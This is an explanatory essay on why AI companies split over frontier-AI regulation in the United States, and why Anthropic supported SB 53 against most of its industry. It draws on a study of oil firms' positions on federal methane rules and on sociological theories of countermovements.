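# Divisions among AI companies over regulation, and the attacks on Anthropic for supporting it

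## The dispute over rules for frontier AI and its parties

Since 2024, the companies that train the most capable AI models have publicly disagreed about whether the law should regulate this work. Most of the dispute has taken place in the United States, where three states have passed rules for such models and Congress has passed none. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supports binding rules. Most of the industry's lobbying groups have opposed them, as have some prominent investors and, since January 2025, the White House. Some opponents accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would benefit its own business.

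### Frontier developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. California gave the term a legal meaning in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the same developer. A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

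The threshold measures how much computing went into a model, which is only a proxy for how dangerous the model is, but a company can usually work out in advance whether it will exceed the threshold. A startup that builds a product on someone else's model falls outside the definition unless it uses that much computing itself.

SB 53 covers a narrow set of harms. The statute's text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. Companies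 also lobby on bills about chatbots for children, biased hiring software and AI layoffs, but the dispute over Anthropic is mostly about catastrophic risk.

### The rules in dispute

The mildest rule is disclosure. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety plan. The company must explain whether and how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, but no official decides whether the plan is good enough. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the official summary for the California Senate's final vote, puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

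California also requires developers to tell a state office about critical safety incidents, such as a death or injury caused by loss of control over a model. They have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Outside audits have met more resistance. Under an audit rule, a developer must let an independent body check whether it follows its safety plan. California's legislators added such a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. New York's legislators dropped a similar clause from their RAISE Act after fierce opposition. Illinois kept one in its SB 315, which MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party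 Oversight* describes as something that "had eluded advocates of the earlier laws".

Liability rules determine who pays when a model causes harm. The civil penalties in SB 53 punish companies that fail to publish, report or follow their own plans, but they do not compensate people injured by a model. Senators negotiating a federal bill in September 2026 wanted to add a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the same draft would let the federal government block a model's release.

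That power is the strongest rule in dispute. California came close to it in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and required them to build in a way to shut their models down.

CSIS finds that the most burdensome proposals have failed and that the laws that passed mirror what leading companies already did voluntarily. A leading company's support for such a law is therefore weak evidence of its sincerity, because the law requires little new from it. The law also adds little burden for a rival that already has a safety plan, so it is a poor way to hinder competitors of the same size.

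### Why the states acted first

Congress has struggled for years to pass AI legislation, and state governments have filled the gap, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted more than 100 new AI laws from more than half the states by 1 July.

Laws on frontier models are much rarer. Newsom signed California's on 29 September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and an amendment in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Illinois followed in mid-2026. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that laws this similar could serve as a national standard if there is no federal one.

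Much of the argument in Washington has been about preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, or of local law by state law. SB 53 preempts local rules on frontier developers adopted after 1 January 2025, according to the bill-tracking service LegiPlex. Opponents of the state laws want Congress to override them in the same way. In July 2025 they tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Another attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed in December.

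President Trump then signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It objects to state regulation on the grounds that fifty sets of rules make compliance hard, particularly for startups, and that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders. The order directs the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, though, and California's law took effect in January 2026.

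Proposals that pair preemption with federal duties have drawn opposition from several sides. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have required an outside audit every six months and suspended state laws on model development for three years. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and narrowed the preemption before introducing it as the FRONTIER Act, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption and to the lack of any channel for whistleblowers in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

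Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and are about to take control. *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (Claims Journal, 2026), a reprinted Reuters story, describes plans for bills on independent testing and liability from January. Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*, reports that Van Hollen, a candidate for majority leader, has included both in his plan. But Trump has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers.

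### The parties

Anthropic is a safety-aligned developer, meaning one that publicly supports binding rules against severe AI risks. The label describes its stated position, not its safety record. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) noted that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to back SB 53. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called for compulsory testing before release and for government power to stop dangerous models, according to *分散还是集中？* (高, 2026), an overview of the dispute for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

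OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argued in 2023 that powerful models should require a licence. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has more recently favoured "reverse federalism", in which a few large states pass near-identical laws and Congress then adopts them for the whole country. Google DeepMind trains Google's Gemini models. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed in July 2026 a federally supervised, industry-funded body to audit models.

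Meta, which trains its own models, and Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers use, want governments to regulate particular uses of AI but not the underlying models. Microsoft sells cloud computing and AI software. Its president, Brad Smith, published a joint letter in July 2026 defending open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops AI, publicly sided with the White House against Anthropic in October 2025.

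Venture capital firms hold shares in many AI companies. Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest, has campaigned against state regulation of AI models. It is also a main funder of Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.

Trade associations lobby for their member companies. TechNet, which lobbies for technology firms, opposed SB 53 together with the California Chamber of Commerce and six other associations. The official list of opponents from 9 September 2025 contains only these eight associations and no frontier developers. A company that dislikes a bill can leave open opposition to its association, so its silence is weak evidence that it consents.

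The White House regards state AI laws as an obstacle in a race with China. David Sacks was its AI adviser when he attacked Anthropic in October 2025, and by August 2026 he was co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. The administration has wavered once, after the limited release in April 2026 of Anthropic's Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Officials considered a government review of the most capable models before release, but in June they settled for a voluntary scheme.

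Safety groups draft and promote many of the bills. In California, a bill's sponsor is often an outside organisation that brings a proposal to a legislator and works to get it passed. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53.

Sociologists call an organised effort to stop or reverse the gains of a social movement a countermovement. If the safety groups are the movement, the 2025 campaign for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws is a clear example. The countermovement includes accelerationists, who want fast development and few legal restraints, and companies that would merely prefer one federal rule to fifty state ones. The term does not imply that either side is right, and some of the people it covers would reject it. Sacks maintains that Anthropic's critics never opposed all regulation, only an industry's use of rules to protect itself from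 competition.

A firm defects, or breaks ranks, when it publicly supports a rule that most of its industry or its trade associations oppose. Anthropic defected when it endorsed SB 53.

### Who disagrees with whom

Talk of a split in Silicon Valley often conflates disagreements between companies, between companies and their investors, and between a company and its staff. In Nolan's account of the October 2025 quarrel, for example, Sacks, then a government official, attacked Anthropic. Reid Hoffman, a partner at Greylock, which has invested in Anthropic, defended it, and Musk, who runs a competitor, endorsed Sacks. None of the three was stating a company's position on a bill.

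Which companies publicly oppose one another changes from rule to rule. Anthropic stood apart on SB 53. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* that in July 2026 it was also the only frontier lab that declined to sign the letter on open-weight models, which Google and OpenAI both signed. On audits, though, Google's proposal is much closer to Anthropic's view than to Meta's. 高 concludes that the companies no longer divide into a safety camp and an accelerationist camp.

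Investors have different things at stake from the companies they own. A large frontier developer has to comply with SB 53 itself, while a venture firm may hold dozens of startups that fall far below the thresholds. The venture firm can still have reason to worry. Engine, a startup advocacy group, argues in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that rules written for the largest models also affect the startups that build on them. An investor may also be another AI company. Google owns a stake in Anthropic and signed the letter that Anthropic would not sign.

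Employees sometimes disagree with their company about regulation too. In September 2024 more than a hundred current and former employees of frontier developers, some of them from OpenAI, publicly supported SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed. California's legislators evidently expected more such dissent, because SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. Dissent can also come from senior staff, and it does not always favour regulation. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has given his own money to Leading the Future, but his personal donation does not represent OpenAI's position.

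Only a company can defect in the sense defined above. Praise from an investor or a petition from employees may push a company towards defecting, but neither is a public position taken by the company itself.

Anthropic publicly supported regulation, and Sacks accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or firm obtains or shapes regulation so that it serves that industry or firm more than the public. Amodei answers that the laws Anthropic supports exempt smaller developers. Engine suspects that the template may still suit the largest developers.

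Anthropic's choice also raises the question of whether one firm's defection weakens the opposition to regulation. Once a large developer endorses a bill, lobbyists can no longer tell legislators that the whole industry objects. But the remaining opponents may unite, raise more money and attack the firm that left.

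## Why a firm supports a rule that its industry opposes

A company that supports a rule its industry opposes annoys allies it will need in its next dispute with legislators, so it must expect something in return. In *Breaking ranks* (2025), Nikolai Drahos, a researcher at the Australian National University, models how firms weigh this choice and applies the model to American oil and gas companies, which split over a federal rule on methane leaks. Drahos built the model for environmental rules, and only parts of it apply to AI.

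### What moves a firm

In the model, a firm's position on a rule depends on how the rule would affect its costs and market share, on pressure from the people and organisations it relies on, and on how inevitable the rule looks.

Complying with a rule costs a firm less if the technology is cheap, and almost nothing if the firm already does what the rule would require. A rule can even be profitable for a firm if it burdens competitors more. A firm that operates in many states may prefer one national rule to several different state rules. But a firm that supports a mild rule, or does not fight it hard, may help bring about a harsher one. Drahos calls this precipitation risk.

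The pressure comes from investors, campaigners, politicians, the public and other firms in the industry. It can change what a firm says, because publicly supporting a rule pleases some of these groups and angers others. It can also change what a firm wants, because firms in an industry share a reputation and the worst performers damage it for everyone. A careful firm may therefore want the government to force careless ones to improve, even if the rule burdens the careful firm too. Earlier theories mostly explained a firm's preference by the rule's direct economic effects on it, and Drahos presents the effect of reputation as a new finding.

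A firm that believes a rule will pass whatever it does gains little by opposing it. Supporting the rule may get the firm a say in the details, because officials listen more to firms that accept the rule in principle. Likewise, if a government is about to repeal a rule, a firm that wants to influence the repeal has a reason to support it.

### The four public positions

Drahos distinguishes the outcome a firm genuinely prefers from the position it takes in public. Outside pressure can reinforce the preference or override it, which gives four combinations.

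| | Outside pressure favours the rule | Outside pressure is against the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **The firm prefers the rule** | Genuine support | Strategic opposition |
| **The firm prefers no rule** | Strategic support | Genuine opposition |

A firm's support for a rule is "genuine" if its public position matches its preference, whatever its reasons. A firm that backs a rule because the rule would ruin a competitor is still a genuine supporter. Evidence that a company sincerely wants a rule therefore does not show whether its reasons are selfish.

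A firm may prefer a rule and still not endorse it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that under the rule a firm would lose 3 but gain 5 in reputation, leaving it better off by 2. If endorsing the rule publicly would lose the firm 4 in standing with its peers, it would stay silent even if its endorsement alone decided whether the rule passed. In practice, an endorsement only makes the rule somewhat more likely to pass, so the firm gains even less by giving one. If the endorsement raises the chance by 25 percentage points, the expected gain is 0.5. And if the rule passes without the firm's help, the firm still gains 2 and keeps its standing with its peers.

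Now suppose investors and campaigners begin to reward firms that endorse the rule, and the reward is worth 5 to the firm. The firm now gains 5.5 and loses 4 by speaking out, so it speaks out, even though the rule itself benefits the firm no more than before.

A firm may also support a rule strategically, even though it would prefer no rule. The rule might cost another firm 6 and bring it a gain in reputation worth 2, for a net loss of 4. If the firm is sure that the rule will pass, it expects that loss whether or not it supports the rule, so a say in the drafting worth 1 is enough reason to support it publicly.

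The cost of 4 in the example stands for two losses that Drahos's interviewees described. A firm that breaks with its industry loses influence over the industry's position on other issues, and it weakens the industry lobbying that it will need again. Both losses are larger for a firm that expects to work with the same allies for many years.

Drahos treats a firm that says nothing as sharing its trade association's position. If the association opposes a rule, a silent member counts as an opponent, whether its opposition is genuine or strategic. This is a sensible way to classify public positions, but it doesn't show what the silent firms actually prefer.

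### Methane rules under three presidents

Methane, the main component of natural gas, is a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from wells, pipelines and storage tanks. Drahos studied the federal Environmental Protection Agency's methane standards for new oil and gas facilities over the period from 2014 to 2021. The Obama administration introduced the standards, the first Trump administration rescinded them and the Biden administration restored them. Because the companies were responding to the same policy each time, any change in their positions must have had a cause other than the policy itself.

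He conducted 71 confidential interviews between 2022 and 2024, including 13 with senior people from oil and gas companies and 15 with trade association officials. The others were with investors, campaigners, government officials, congressional staff, scientists and industry experts. He also read thousands of pages of internal documents, released by a congressional inquiry, from four large oil companies and the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's largest trade association. The documents help to check the interviews, since executives who explain their decisions years later have reason to remember the more creditable motives.

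Under Obama the industry was united. Its trade associations and more than thirty companies opposed the standards or asked for weaker ones. The largest oil companies backed their associations or kept quiet. A few companies told regulators or their associations in private that they favoured federal regulation, but none said so publicly. One executive told Drahos that many in the industry regarded companies that departed from its position as "heretics". Chief executives lobbied each other to keep to that position. Others feared that any concession would lead to more regulation, because a rule for new facilities obliged the agency to write one for existing facilities, which were far more numerous. The agency still finalised the standards in June 2016.

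The oil and gas industry split over federal methane rules after Trump took office and moved to repeal them. Twelve companies publicly supported federal methane regulation, beginning with ExxonMobil, BP, Shell and Equinor. By then leaks had become cheaper to find and fix, and the large companies were already reducing their own. Some also disliked following different rules in different states. Dominion Energy, which ran interstate pipelines, asked for a consistent national standard.

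Investors had meanwhile become much more insistent. In 2015, 37 investors with $100 billion in assets backed a letter asking companies to support methane rules. In August 2019, 140 investors with more than $5.5 trillion backed a similar statement. The large companies were also worried about the future of gas, which they sold as a cleaner fuel than coal. Studies that found leaks well above the official figures threatened that claim. BP argued that voluntary cuts by a few companies would not satisfy investors, customers or politicians, because the rest of the industry would keep leaking methane.

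Some executives suspected a less worthy motive. They accused the large companies of "culling the herd", since complex rules cost a small operator proportionally more. Three interviewees from companies that supported the rule denied this. Drahos finds more evidence that the large companies were worried about the reputation of gas, but he does not rule out the other motive, and a company could have had both.

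Their position caused problems for the twelve companies. An executive at one of them said that the company's standing with its peers had suffered, and an internal Shell email mentioned "heartburn" with the Trump administration. The companies also failed to save the standards, which the agency repealed in August 2020, according to Harvard's environmental law programme (EELP), which tracks the rule.

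Under Biden, most of the industry came to support federal methane regulation. API announced its general support, four more companies did the same, and two other trade associations backed a congressional resolution to cancel Trump's repeal. Democrats controlled both chambers and needed only a simple majority to pass it. Biden signed the resolution on 30 June 2021 (EPA, 2021). Drahos attributes much of the change to the inevitability of regulation. API's documents show that it wanted a say in the rules.

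Later events suggest that much of this support was shallow. In December 2023 the agency issued a stricter rule that also covered existing wells. Within months, industry groups challenged it in court, and API and another association asked the agency to reconsider it (Harvard EELP, 2026). The second Trump administration postponed the rule's deadlines in 2025, and the rule never took full effect, according to ABC News' *Trump plans to loosen restrictions on methane emissions from oil drilling* (2026). In April 2026 the agency relaxed some of the rule's requirements further than it had first proposed.

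The agency proposed a much larger retreat on 27 October 2026. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a plan to abolish the programme in which certified outside monitors report very large leaks, to set separate standards for some types of well, and to let oil producers burn off gas that the 2024 rule would have made them sell. The agency expects the changes to save $45 billion. The public has at least 48 days to comment on the proposal.

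Most of the companies still want to keep some federal rules, but without strict requirements, meaningful outside monitoring or financial penalties, according to *‘And Not Much More’*, a September 2026 investigation by Fieldnotes, a watchdog group critical of the industry. Fieldnotes counted at least 38 discussions about methane between industry and the agency in the administration's first year. Some of those it contacted objected to how it described their aims, though Fieldnotes reports that none refuted its specific factual claims.

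Drahos noted that the companies he studied took positions on whether there should be a federal rule, but that it was unclear how strict a rule they would accept. A company can keep its public promise to support regulation while lobbying to remove the regulation's substantive requirements. Anyone judging an AI company's support for "a federal framework" should therefore look at what it says about particular clauses.

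The 2021 resolution may still have had a lasting effect. Jeff Holmstead, a former head of the agency's air office who now works at the law firm Bracewell, argued that the resolution gives the agency legal authority over methane (Bracewell, 2026). The agency planned to keep a methane rule with changes the industry wanted, even as it tried to end climate regulation more broadly.

### What regulation would cost an AI developer

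Nothing like Drahos's interviews and internal documents exists for AI developers. Some motives are documented only in the sense that a company has stated them publicly or in a filing. Others are inferred from what a company sells and who controls it.

When it gave its reasons for supporting SB 53, Anthropic (2025) wrote that the bill would formalise what it already did, and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar approaches. The large oil companies that were already fixing their leaks were in the same position. Anthropic had little to change, which helps to explain why it could endorse the bill. This doesn't explain why it was the only major developer to do so, because the others had the same advantage.

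The company also argued that as models become more powerful, competition could give developers growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure work. A developer that delays a release for more tests, or publishes a model's weaknesses, risks losing customers to one that does neither. If the law requires both to disclose, disclosure no longer puts the careful developer at a disadvantage. Some oil companies wanted a federal standard for much the same reason. They already faced strict state rules, and their competitors elsewhere did not.

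Anthropic's later conduct fits this argument. In October 2026 it filed an S-1, the registration statement American companies submit before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer who follows AI safety, concludes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow the development of frontier models only if the whole industry does. A company that will not slow down alone has a good reason to want a law that slows everyone. A sceptic could add that its caution requires no sacrifice until such a law exists.

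Anthropic said that it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state laws, but that AI was advancing too fast to wait for Washington. Opponents of state laws also object to the patchwork. Federal rules would spare a company from following many different laws. Preempting state laws without replacing them would do the same, but would also spare the company from regulation. A company's dislike of the patchwork is therefore weak evidence of whether it wants binding rules.

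Anthropic's rivals probably worry more than Anthropic does about precipitation risk, the chance that one law will lead to stricter ones. In its statement endorsing SB 53, Anthropic also asked for more detailed disclosure and for regulators to have the power to update the rules. Less than a year after California passed SB 53, which has no audit requirement, Illinois passed a law that has one. A developer that could accept SB 53 but not what might follow would have had a reason to oppose the bill or say nothing. This is an inference, and a developer is unlikely to confirm it, because that would mean admitting the bill itself was tolerable.

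The cost of a rule to a company also depends on whether its business relies on open-weight models. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it cannot recall the model or reliably monitor how people use it. Requiring such a developer to publish a safety plan costs it little more than it costs Anthropic, which keeps its parameters private. Requiring developers to be able to shut a model down, as SB 1047 did, could make open release impossible. Companies that build products on free models, or sell chips to the people who run them, would then lose business as well. These are inferences from how the companies earn money, and they explain opposition to strong rules better than opposition to disclosure.

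### Who puts pressure on AI developers

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from other businesses, its biggest customers according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). A bank or hospital that puts a model into its own products takes on some of the risk if the model misbehaves, so it may prefer a supplier with a reputation for caution. Supporting regulation could strengthen that reputation. But this motive is inferred, and customers have other reasons to stay. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported in July that businesses were still paying Anthropic premium prices despite a backlash over its costs and restrictions, and that its models ranked at the top of most independent benchmarks. Customers who want the best model may not care about its maker's politics.

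That same month, more than 1,100 people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers signed a petition asking the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. Anthropic joined it as a company. AI developers compete hard for a small number of researchers, so researchers' opinions should matter to them. Oil executives also worried about recruitment, as the number of petroleum engineering graduates halved between 2016 and 2021. But the petition also shows that staff opinion can have little effect on a company's position. Some signatories worked at companies that have fought regulation, and the petition asked for tools, which are easier to agree on than a bill.

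The AI and methane cases differ most in investor pressure. The investors who pressed oil companies to support the methane rule managed trillions of dollars and worried that climate change would hurt their portfolios. In AI, the investors who have campaigned most visibly, such as Andreessen Horowitz, want less regulation. Some of Anthropic's investors have defended the company, but that is much weaker pressure than 140 funds asking a whole industry to accept a rule.

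Anthropic's leaders may be freer than most to ignore investors. The company is a public benefit corporation, so the law lets its directors weigh a public purpose against profit. The founders will largely control it through a special class of shares, according to Mowshowitz, and together with employees they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to protect the company's mission. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that the company warned investors its directors may be hard to replace.

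Such a structure permits a company to support regulation but does not make it do so, and it would protect the founders just as well if they changed their minds. The founders also still need money, even though they control the votes. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. The company must keep growing to pay for that, so a rule that seriously slowed its sales would threaten its finances.

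*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that AI company leaders will lobby against limits because they owe their positions partly to their belief in the benefits of advanced AI and will expect enormous personal rewards from building it. Anthropic's leaders have as much to gain as their rivals, so this argument, which infers motives from incentives, does not easily explain the company's support for regulation. It could still fit Anthropic's support for SB 53 if that law limits very little, but it does not explain Amodei's later call for a government power to stop dangerous models.

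*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found strong public support for regulation in every one, regardless of political ideology. But this support puts no pressure on companies until someone organises it. Campaigners against methane emissions filmed leaking gas, worked with investors and publicised the companies that endorsed the methane rule. AI safety groups have nothing comparable to film. Companies can also doubt that people who favour regulation will choose a candidate or a chatbot on that basis.

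Government pressure currently discourages AI companies from supporting regulation. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) recounts that the White House attacked Anthropic in October 2025 after its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay on why people should fear AI. The attack gave developers that privately agreed with Anthropic another reason to stay quiet. Like Anthropic, the oil companies that defied Trump over methane had annoyed an administration they needed, so this part of the model applies well to AI companies.

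It is harder to judge whether regulation was inevitable. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. He had vetoed the previous bill, so his signature was not certain, but SB 53 followed the advice of a group he had convened. Anthropic may have expected the bill to pass and wanted the goodwill of the people who would write the next one. That explanation fits its later support for federal rules less well, because Congress had not passed them and the president opposed them. On the evidence so far, Anthropic looks more like a genuine supporter than a strategic one, in Drahos's narrow sense of the word.

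If the Democratic victory in November 2026 convinces AI companies that a federal law is likely, more of them should announce, for strategic reasons, that they favour regulation in principle. The American Petroleum Institute (API) did this for methane in 2021. Any such change may be slower this time, because Trump could veto a law, which makes it less certain than the methane resolution was.

### Where the methane model fits AI badly

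Drahos expects his theory to apply to climate policy in other polluting industries and makes no claim about AI. He warns that methane was an easy case because companies knew how to stop the leaks, the work was fairly cheap, and they could sell the gas they saved. He expects an industry to stay united against an expensive rule.

SB 53 is cheap to comply with in the same way, but some of the other proposals are not. Nobody knows how to make a very capable model reliably safe, so a developer can't meet a rule that requires this just by spending more. If the government could block a release, a developer might lose months of revenue from a model that cost billions to train. By Drahos's reasoning, no frontier developer should support such a power, yet Anthropic does. Perhaps it expects its own models to be approved and a rival's to be blocked, or perhaps it values its reputation more than the revenue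 it would probably lose to a delay.

Its leaders may also believe that the danger is real. Drahos's model has little room for this, because it assumes that firms pursue economic goals and value reputation for commercial reasons. That assumption is reasonable for an oil company with scattered shareholders, but less so for a company whose founders control it and say they started it to make AI safer. The leaders have stated their belief repeatedly, even to prospective investors. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told them its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But a lawyer might put that sentence in a filing merely to prevent lawsuits, and Mowshowitz thinks that the filing as a whole plays the danger down.

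AI companies can also appeal to national security, an argument that had no real counterpart in the methane dispute. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) shows how developers' submissions to the US government tied lighter regulation to competition with foreign rivals. Anthropic used this language too, warning that authoritarian governments were courting American AI companies. The appeal makes opposing a rule look patriotic, so opposition does less damage to a company's reputation. It also makes breaking with the industry riskier, because critics can accuse a company that supports regulation of helping China.

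The twelve oil companies also declared their support later in the process than Anthropic did. None of them publicly backed the methane standards when Obama first proposed them in 2015. They spoke up once the standards were in place, their own leaks were falling and a new administration wanted to repeal the rule. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law, when a developer could still stay silent and hope for a veto by the governor.

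## What happens to an industry's opposition when a firm leaves it

Sociologists have long argued that movements gain when powerful people are divided, which suggests that a defection such as Anthropic's should help AI safety groups. But they based that argument mostly on civil rights campaigns and protests against governments, and of the industries that split in the past, some fared well and others badly.

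### When countermovements form

In a standard account of countermovements from 1996, the sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg described a movement and its countermovement as rivals that make opposing demands on the government and compete for the attention of the press and the public. In *Environmental Countermovements*, Brulle and Aronczyk (2019) apply this description to the opponents of climate policy.

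Meyer and Staggenborg expected a countermovement to form under three conditions, according to *Kontrahnutí v perspektivách sociologie sociálních hnutí* (Vidomus, 2011), a Czech review of three decades of research on countermovements. The original movement has to show signs of success, such as press coverage or influence on legislation, it has to threaten somebody's interests, and its opponents need allies and resources among elites, meaning people and organisations with unusual money or power. A threat produces more opposition when people can describe it as a threat to something broad, such as prosperity or freedom, than when it concerns only a single stretch of forest.

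More recent work supports the condition about success. *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions*, which covers organisations opposed to climate policy around the world from 1990 to 2018, argues that they emerge in reaction to what governments do. A law imposes costs on particular groups and gives them something definite to attack. A crushing victory seldom provokes a countermovement, because the losers see no hope of reversing it, but such victories are rare. Vidomus describes a more common pattern, in which a movement's early wins alarm its opponents, who then organise against it. For example, the Knights of Labor, an American workers' organisation of the 1880s, grew so fast that employers combined against it, and it collapsed.

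Under the three conditions, a corporate defection could either weaken or strengthen the opposition. If a safety group persuades a large company to endorse a bill, the countermovement loses a possible supporter. But the endorsement is also a sign that the movement is succeeding, and Meyer and Staggenborg expected success to mobilize opponents.

Meyer and Staggenborg hypothesized that conflicts between movements and countermovements are more likely to arise and last in federal countries, such as the United States, Canada and Germany, than in unitary ones, such as France and Italy. In a federal country, different levels of government can compete, so a side that loses at one level can try another. Opponents of state AI laws did this when they asked Congress to preempt those laws. The political scientist Samuel Peleg objected that Israel, which has a unitary government, has had a long conflict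 of this kind between the settler movement Gush Emunim and the peace movement Peace Now. He concluded that a society's division over basic values matters more than a divided government.

The claim that a countermovement weakens when a company leaves it is a later inference from Meyer and Staggenborg's condition about elite support, not a claim of their own. If elite support sustains a countermovement, and a large company is part of the elite, then the company's departure should weaken the countermovement. The inference holds only if the company was providing something that the remaining supporters cannot easily replace.

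Brulle (2020), in *Denialism*, draws partly on other sociologists to argue that threatened elites deliberately foster countermovements to protect their interests. This suggests that unity among elites matters. Brulle also stresses that the American opposition to climate policy included nearly a hundred conservative think tanks as well as an industry defending its market. Many of the think tanks' supporters saw climate policy as a threat to economic liberty, and a company's change of position does not change their minds. The same should be true of accelerationists who oppose AI regulation on principle.

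### Divided elites

The argument that divided elites help movements comes from political opportunity theory, which explains a movement's fortunes by its political circumstances. Kriesi's *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements* credits the political scientist Sidney Tarrow with adding conflicts among elites to the theory in 1989. Doug McAdam had already found such conflicts important in his 1982 study of the American civil rights movement. According to Ramos's *Opportunity for Whom?* (2008), McAdam concluded that Black Americans mobilised more when elites were divided, allies were available, politics was more open to them and the state repressed them less. Other researchers have found the opposite, that people mobilise when they feel threatened and their opportunities are closing.

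Ramos also cites Meyer and Staggenborg for the idea that movements can create their own opportunities by changing political alignments. On this view, a safety group can try to bring about a company's defection instead of waiting for it, as campaigners did when they took the methane issue to oil companies' investors.

The theory has done poorly in tests. *Protest and Political Opportunities* (Meyer 2004), by the same David Meyer, reviews the few studies that compared it with other explanations. In the largest, a team led by Jeff Goodwin checked a hundred books about different movements for four kinds of opportunity, including divided elites and elite allies, and found at least one in only 59 of the books. The test was rough, because it included cultural movements such as hip-hop, which make few demands on governments, and the people coding the books often disagreed. Still, none of the four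 was found in two-fifths of the books, so the theory is a weak basis for predicting what one company's endorsement will do.

Meyer points out that the conditions that help a movement recruit and protest can differ from those that help it change policy, a distinction that matters for AI. American campaigners against nuclear weapons drew their largest support when the government was hostile and they had little chance of influencing it. When the White House welcomed them, visible activism declined. Evidence that divisions among elites increase protest therefore does not show that those divisions help get laws passed. Some of the studies Meyer lists deal with policy. One found that homeless people's campaigns had more influence in American cities where they had sympathetic allies, but an ally inside city government can do things that a friendly company cannot.

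*A Neglected Mechanism of Social Movement Political Influence* (2014) makes the closest published argument to the one about corporate defection. It argues that campaigners can target the companies that press politicians to reject a reform, instead of targeting the politicians. If those companies become less able or less willing to fight, the politicians face less pressure and the reform has a better chance of passing.

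This mechanism is plausible, and a defection would be an extreme case of it, because the company stops resisting and starts to help. But it works only if the company had been resisting and enough companies give way for politicians to notice the difference. They may not notice if one of five large opponents stops lobbying, because the other four would continue.

### Does unity make business powerful?

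The inference about defection also assumes that a united industry is a strong one, and there are good reasons to think so. According to *Advocating inaction* (Brulle 2022), coalitions pool money and political contacts across industries. They also present their members as legitimate participants in politics, which protects the members' reputations. A company that lobbies alone gets neither benefit.

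In *American Business and Political Power* (2000), the political scientist Mark Smith challenged the assumption that business gets its way when it is united. He used the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce to identify questions on which American business as a whole was united between the 1950s and the 1990s, and found that business often lost on them. Business unites on broad questions, such as company taxes, union rights and regulation that affects many industries. Voters notice these questions and the parties fight over them, so legislators pay attention to public opinion, and the outcome depends heavily on who won the last election. A single company seeking a small change to the tax code meets much less resistance, because few people outside the company know or care.

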